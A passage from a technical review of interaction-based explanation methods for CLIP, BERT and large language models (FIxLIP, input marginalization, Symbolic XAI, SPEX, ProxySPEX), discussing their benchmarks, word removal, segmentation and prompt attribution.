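Moeller and colleagues use the boxes to evaluate CLIP as well as their own method. Further training on COCO raised the share of correct patches from 63.3% to 83.2% for a version of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset, and they conclude that CLIP had become better at matching words to objects. Their conclusion is plausible, but when a high score falls outside the box, the test alone doesn't show whether the error comes from CLIP or from the explanation. About half of the clearest failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together,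 such as bathrooms and baseball fields. Errors may also arise because Moeller and colleagues explain a late layer of each network, where the representation of one patch already contains information from others.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, remove inputs instead of taking derivatives. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words and records the similarity between image and text each time. It then fits a score to every patch, word and pair so that their sums reproduce these similarities as closely as possible. A pair can be a patch and a word, two patches, or two words.

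Each patch or word stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, every combination of visible patches and words is equally likely. A higher p favours inputs with less removed, which should be closer to CLIP's training data. CLIP processes images and text in separate networks, so FIxLIP can process 1,000 altered images and 1,000 altered captions once each, then compare all million pairs. This made the model evaluations more than 20 times as fast and the whole explanation about five times as fast.

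To test the scores, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and named between one and four of the objects in the text. They measured the share of the total interaction that had the right sign, meaning positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the rest of the image. The table gives averages over 500 inputs. XCLIP is Moeller and colleagues' method.

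| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The decline in the first row follows from the design of the test, because a method without pairs gives each patch the same score for every word and so can't link four words to four different objects. XCLIP did better than FIxLIP when the text named several objects, but it was much worse at finding which patches and words raise or lower the similarity when we remove them. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this weakness to XCLIP's lack of main effects and of interactions within the image or the text. XCLIP is therefore the better choice for locating the object that a word refers to, and FIxLIP for predicting the effect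 of removals.

In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the photograph containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP's answer was correct but relied partly on this spurious match. A single score for the patch would not have shown which caption word the patch matched.

FIxLIP becomes harder to use as the number of patches grows. An image with 196 patches and a 30-word caption together have 25,425 pairs of features. For such inputs, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the patches and words with the largest individual scores. Keeping 72, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs. As with PredDiff, this selection can miss strong interactions.

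### Effects of segmentation and patches

How an image is divided into regions affects which interactions we find. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it finds a bill and at least one of a heron's two legs, and 0 otherwise. If both legs are in one region, removing the bill, the legs or both always lowers the output by 1, so the raw joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each leg has its own region, removing one leg changes nothing, and the joint effect of the bill and either leg is 0. The two legs then have a joint effect of +1 with each other, which we couldn't measure when they shared a region. If a single region contains the bill and both legs, we can measure only a main effect.

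In the MNIST study, dividing the images into smaller regions reduced the joint effects. With the autoencoder, the scales of the joint-effect maps extended to 0.2–1 bit for about 50 superpixels, but only to 0.004–0.05 bits for about 150. With patches from training images, the decrease was smaller, from 0.25–0.5 bits to 0.1–0.4 bits. The decrease was probably larger with the autoencoder because it can rebuild a small missing region from its surroundings. The sizes of joint effects from a coarse and a fine segmentation are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

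Replacement patches, such as two grey squares, can also create an interaction. Schnake and colleagues warn that a solid black or white patch adds sharp edges unlike the shadows and objects that normally cover part of a face. More realistic replacements do not entirely solve this problem. A factorising imputer combines parts of two different reconstructions, so a pen stroke may break off at the border between two regions. Such breaks could cause some of the strong interactions between neighbouring regions of the digits.

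Blücher and colleagues repeated both image studies using patches from training images to fill the removed regions. The most strongly interacting regions of the digits stayed the same, though the maps were less sparse. For the birds, the largest interactions were mostly similar, and random regions still had small joint effects. The results therefore do not depend on one particular imputer. But single-colour patches and patches from other photographs both add edges to a bird photograph, so an interaction caused by edges could appear with either.

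Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the segmentation algorithm, SAM, with another one, Quickshift, or used no segmentation. On ImageNet, this changed the ROAD score by at most 0.01 for three of the four networks, but for ResNet the score fell from 0.26 to 0.18 without segmentation. On the bird photographs, leaving out segmentation lowered the score by between 0.04 and 0.09 for three networks and raised it by 0.02 for the fourth. These scores are for the complete map, so they don't measure whether the method still found the same groups of pixels.

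They also checked whether SAM's bias toward meaningful objects hides a network's use of meaningless ones. They trained a digit classifier on images in which an irrelevant patch indicated the correct digit. H-Sets highlighted the patch instead of the digit, so the segmentation did not conceal the shortcut. However, a method that scores single pixels could pass the same test.

For CLIP, we can avoid artificial patches by changing the caption instead of the image. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible but wrong one. The score between the replaced word and the object's box fell in 95.2% of cases. In a second set, with captions generated from templates, it fell in 74.1%. Both captions in each pair are ordinary sentences and the photograph stays the same, so edges and unnatural colours can't explain the change.

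## Interactions in text classifiers and language models

Swapping one object for another in a caption leaves an ordinary sentence, but removing a word often doesn't. Text is otherwise easier to work with than images, because it already comes divided into words and phrases. We also know roughly which interactions to expect from negation and contrast.

### What removing a word can mean

We can remove a word from the sentence "The food was not bad" in several ways. We can delete it, but while deleting "not" leaves a complete sentence, deleting "bad" leaves "The food was not". We can replace the word with a placeholder, such as the symbol a model uses for unknown words. This keeps the other words in position, but the placeholder may have been rare in the classifier's training data. We can also average the classifier's predictions over substitute words from a language model, which is PredDiff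 applied to text.

This last option is input marginalization. Kim and colleagues take the substitutes from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so they skip substitutes with a probability below 1 in 100,000. That leaves an average of 791 per gap, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation.

The scores depend on how well the language model predicts text on the subject. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "movie" in their examples fell from 0.631 to 0.321, and that of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007. Neither word should affect the sentiment much, so the lower scores are more plausible.

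To test input marginalization, they replaced the highest-scoring words one by one and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Input marginalization did better than masking. But the test, like the method, used BERT to replace words, and *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) showed that this choice determines the result. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for film-review sentences (SST-2) and for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (e-SNLI).

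| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT substitutes | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT substitutes | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method does better on tests that remove words the way it does. Pham and colleagues therefore also removed the top-scoring words from the training texts and retrained the classifier. When they deleted 10% of the words, accuracy fell to 74.6% with the deletion scores and 76.2% with input marginalization, a small but significant advantage for deletion. The other retraining comparisons showed no significant difference, and Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization is better than deletion.

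They also object that a predictable word always scores close to zero. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the average prediction hardly changes, however the classifier uses the word. The score stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's weights.

We saw the same behaviour with nearly identical features, and it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which words a classifier uses. The two-set decomposition reduces the problem. If Y is "stepping" and Z is "stone", we hide both words when drawing replacements, so the language model can no longer guess one from the other.

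Kim and colleagues' formula for removing two words draws the second replacement given the first, and when they remove only one word, the other is still in BERT's input. Combining their one-word and two-word scores could therefore produce a joint effect even for a classifier that adds up a separate score for each word. Filling both gaps from a single pass of BERT, and using those draws for every removal, avoids this.

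### A worked negation

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following log-odds of a positive review. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| The food was not bad | 1 |
| The food was bad | −2 |
| The food was not | −1 |
| The food was | 0 |
| The food was very bad | −3 |
| The food was not good | −2 |
| The food was very good | 3 |

With deletion, we need only the first four rows. Removing "not" lowers the score by 3, removing "bad" lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 1. The raw joint effect is 1 − 3 − 2 = −4.

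For the version with substitutes, suppose the first gap is filled with "not" or "very" and the second with "bad" or "good", independently and with equal probability. The average score is then −1 after removing "not", −0.5 after removing "bad" and −0.25 after removing both.

| | "not" | "bad" | Joint effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, raw | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Deletion, shielded | −1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
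| Substitutes, raw | 2 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 1.25 |
| Substitutes, shielded | −0.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The shielded effects are closer to how most people would describe the sentence, with "not" and "bad" each negative but positive together. The raw main effects have the opposite sign because each word supports the positive classification when the other is present. Oh calls a feature "reversed" when the context changes the direction of its effect, as it does for both words here.

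Deletion gives a larger joint effect here, partly because the substitutes include the original words half the time. Deletion also relies on the score for the fragment "The food was not", which the version with substitutes never uses. If the classifier scored that fragment −3 instead of −1, the shielded joint effect would rise from 4 to 6, even though the scores for all the complete sentences would be the same.

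### Negation and phrases in BERT

Schnake and colleagues studied the predictions of a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. For "not very good", they divided the prediction among all groups of words. The largest contributions came from the pair "not" and "good" and from all three words together. In "That was not bad", the pair "not" and "bad" had a high score, while each word without the other had a low one.

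They also compared two scores for longer phrases with human labels, using 200 examples from each of two datasets. One score includes the phrase's interactions with the rest of the text, and the other leaves them out. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators rated each phrase without seeing the sentence, and the score without context matched their ratings better. In the Movie Reviews dataset, annotators read the whole review and marked the passages that supported its verdict, and the score with context matched their labels better.

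The right score therefore depends on whether we want to know what a phrase means by itself or what it contributes to the text. The agreement with the SST ratings is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. If we calculate the score without context by deleting the other words, it is the classifier's output for the phrase alone, so the comparison mostly measures how well the classifier rates phrases.

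### The word-flipping test

Schnake and colleagues then removed words one at a time, trying to make the classifier's score for the target class either fall as fast as possible or stay high as long as possible. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for 170 SST texts and 97 longer reviews.

| Method | SST, fast fall (lower is better) | SST, slow fall (higher is better) | Reviews, fast fall | Reviews, slow fall |
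|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic XAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
| PredDiff | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
| Random order | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Symbolic XAI was best in every column. Schnake and colleagues attribute this to its queries about the presence and absence of words, but how it orders the words may also matter. At each step, it removes the remaining word that gives the lowest score to the query "all the words removed so far, and this one, are absent". If we calculate the contributions by deletion, that score is the classifier's output without those words, which is the next point on the curve.

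Symbolic XAI therefore optimises the curve used to score it in the test, one step at a time. PredDiff, in contrast, had to set its whole order using only the intact text. If we recalculated PredDiff by deletion after each removal and always removed the most relevant word next, we would get the same order as Symbolic XAI. This would take 210 model runs for a 20-word sentence instead of about 20.

The test thus shows the advantage of updating the order, which comes partly from interactions. Once "terrible" is removed, a redundant "awful" becomes important. The test does not show that the queries explain the prediction better than PredDiff's scores do. It would be fairer if the contributions came from tracing the prediction back through the network, because the query's score would then only estimate the classifier's output. PredDiff's fixed order also achieved most of Symbolic XAI's gain over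 a random order, with 81% for the fast fall on SST and 84% on the longer reviews.

### "A but B"

In a sentence such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the part after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment. Schnake and colleagues took 36 sentences of this form in which the two parts had opposite sentiments and the second part matched the correct answer. For each, they searched for the query that best summarised BERT's prediction. The best query for the example above was "delightfully" without "Strange it is".

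The best query included words from B in 83.9% of cases and excluded words from A in 93.5%. These percentages match 26 and 29 out of 31 sentences but no whole numbers out of 36, so the count may cover only 31 sentences.

Schnake and colleagues conclude that the model ignores A. To check this, they classified 410 such sentences using B alone, and the number classified correctly went from 347 (84.63%) to 346 (84.39%). This gives their conclusion some support, because A points towards the wrong answer and we would expect accuracy to rise without it if it had much influence. But some predictions could have become correct while others became wrong, so we would need to compare them sentence by sentence.

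The queries are ambiguous because one that excludes A fits well whether A contributes nothing or counts against the predicted class. The two-point formula could help separate these cases, with A as one feature set and B as the other. It takes only four model runs per sentence if we delete the words.

### Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 8 trillion groups of five, so we can't measure them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these groups matter and searches for them without checking each one.

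They mask words with the placeholder for unknown words and describe the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each group of words. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the shielded joint effect averaged over all possible sets of other visible words. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. Choose 256 masks according to a random pattern and run the model on each. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every group's coefficient is part of exactly one sum. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
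2. Repeat the runs after switching certain words from visible to hidden and vice versa. This reverses the sign of a group's coefficient if the switched words include an odd number of the group's members. For example, switching "never" reverses the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but switching both words does not.
3. Identify the group from its pattern of signs. SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, so it can often identify the group even if small coefficients distort some of the signs.
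4. Subtract the coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so the search continues until it finds no more.

SPEX does this with three random patterns. In the main experiments, it took 16,128 model runs for 8 to 11 words and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000 words. The number of runs therefore grows slowly with length, but SPEX makes little sense for short texts. A text of 14 words or fewer has at most 16,384 possible masks, so trying them all takes fewer runs than SPEX's nominal budget.

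Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well the coefficients predict the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. They tested a small BERT-type classifier on film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The table gives the best single-feature method and, where feasible, a method that fits all pairs.

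| Task | Length | Single features | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
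| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Single-feature scores miss a large part of the variation in every row, so interactions matter. For inputs of moderate length, however, fitting all pairs was nearly as good as SPEX or slightly better. SPEX's advantage is that it still works when there are too many pairs to fit.

One of its examples is a modified version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from five people. GPT-4o mini was asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", and was told that pulling it may cause physical strain. It answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the wording of the original puzzle misled the model.

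Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about physical strain. This was surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, but when they removed it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This improvement is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, although it confirms only the effect of the sentence, not of any particular interaction.

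### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs by using another regularity. In their analysis of 20 texts and captioned images, most strong interactions contained smaller groups that were also strong. The method has four steps:

1. Hide random sets of words and record the model's output for each. For n words, the number of runs is between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n.
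2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which words are visible.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs.

Measuring interactions this way in a 256-word review takes between 4,096 and 16,384 model runs. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations of film-review classifications and image captions. Across four datasets, its explanations were also about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from single-feature regression.

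Butler and colleagues report that, on average, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. This hierarchy is partly a consequence of describing the model with Fourier coefficients. If a model responds only when three particular words are all visible, the coefficients of the three words, the three pairs and the triple are all equally large. The hierarchy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model builds larger combinations from smaller ones.

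It is still useful for the search, because trees add one word at a time and need an early split that improves the prediction, which an XOR lacks. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when boosted trees performed poorly on an artificial function with ten groups of five features and no effects from smaller groups.

ProxySPEX uses a Fourier step whose computation can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d, so it has to leave out part of what a deep tree has learned. ProxySHAP, the tree-based estimator from Thies and colleagues, avoids both the step and the omission. It beat ProxySPEX on benchmarks that included language tasks.

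### How sparse the interactions are

Three papers from 2026 support the assumption that only a few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's outputs for every possible mask. All the interactions together reproduce these outputs by construction.

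*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern for 12 combinations of models and datasets, with models such as Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. It also states that interactions must be sparse if the network does not rely on combinations of very many words and its output does not drop too quickly as more words are hidden. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that most interactions were close to zero as well.

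Sparsity depends on the kind of interaction we count. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses AND interactions, which require all the words in a group to be present, and OR interactions, which require at least one. A single OR interaction can describe a set of redundant words that would otherwise need many Harsanyi dividends.

A method can also find fewer interactions than the model contains. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in reviews of 8 to 15 words but only 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. Long reviews presumably contain at least as many interactions as short ones, so SPEX probably misses more of the weak ones, which would also explain why its faithfulness falls.

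### Split words and broken sentences

Language models process tokens, which can be parts of words. A model might split "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". If we treat each token as a feature, hiding "un" leaves "watchable", and we get a strong joint effect that reflects spelling more than the sentence's meaning. If we use substitutes instead, a language model may predict the missing piece from the rest of the word, so the piece scores close to zero, like "stepping".

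We can avoid both problems by treating the whole word as one feature set. Kang and colleagues use words or sentences as features, not tokens. We must then choose the substitutes carefully, because a language model that fills the gaps left by a three-token word may replace it with three short words.

Ungrammatical text is a smaller problem for PredDiff than for methods that hide many words. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word reduced classifiers' accuracy only slightly. They also tested LIME, which hides about half the words at a time and fits a score to each word. Replacing the hidden words with BERT's suggestions consistently improved LIME in their retraining tests, though not its agreement with human annotations.

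This matters for SPEX and ProxySPEX, which also hide about half of the words. In a 1,000-word text, almost every random mask hides between 450 and 550 of them. The faithfulness tests use the same kind of mask, so a high score shows only that the coefficients describe the model's behaviour on texts full of placeholders, and the same interactions may not matter in the intact text. I would use these methods to find candidate groups, then measure each group by replacing its words with realistic substitutes and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

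### From class scores to generated text

The two-point formula needs a numerical output, which a classifier provides but a language model's written answer does not. Kang and colleagues therefore keep the original answer fixed and measure the average probability of its tokens after changing the prompt. This score depends on the exact wording, so it falls even if the model would now give the same answer in different words. In a long answer, averaging can also hide a large change in the probability of one decisive word.

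The joint effect also depends on the scale used for the model's output. Two sentences in the prompt that independently support an answer can have a joint effect on its probability, as the clinic's tests did. For the trolley problem, Kang and colleagues instead used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". This difference is close to the log-odds that worked best for the clinic, and it suits any question with a natural alternative answer.

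We also have to decide how to treat the words the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the French sentence "Le chien est noir" ("The dog is black"). The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so they can correctly receive a high score if we want to explain the next word. But the model wrote them, so their scores don't show which part of the prompt led to the answer. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for confusing these two questions.

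Scoring the whole answer avoids this confusion. The log-probability of the complete answer given the prompt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If we change only the prompt, the change in this sum measures how much the prompt supports the answer as a whole.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies an idea close to input marginalization to prompts. It lets a prompt token take any value in the vocabulary instead of deleting it, and computes the score entirely from the model's own next-token probabilities. Using the language model as its own imputer is appealing because the replacements match text that is likely under the model, whereas BERT's suggestions may not.

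*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures how the presence of one prompt token changes the importance of another, averaged over up to 100 tokens of the answer. In a test with the Gemma 3 language model, the presence of "embolism" made "pulmonary" more important, but the presence of "pulmonary" made "embolism" less important. PredDiff's joint effect, which measures changes in the output, cannot show such a difference because removing Z always changes the effect of Y by the same amount as removing Y changes the effect of Z.
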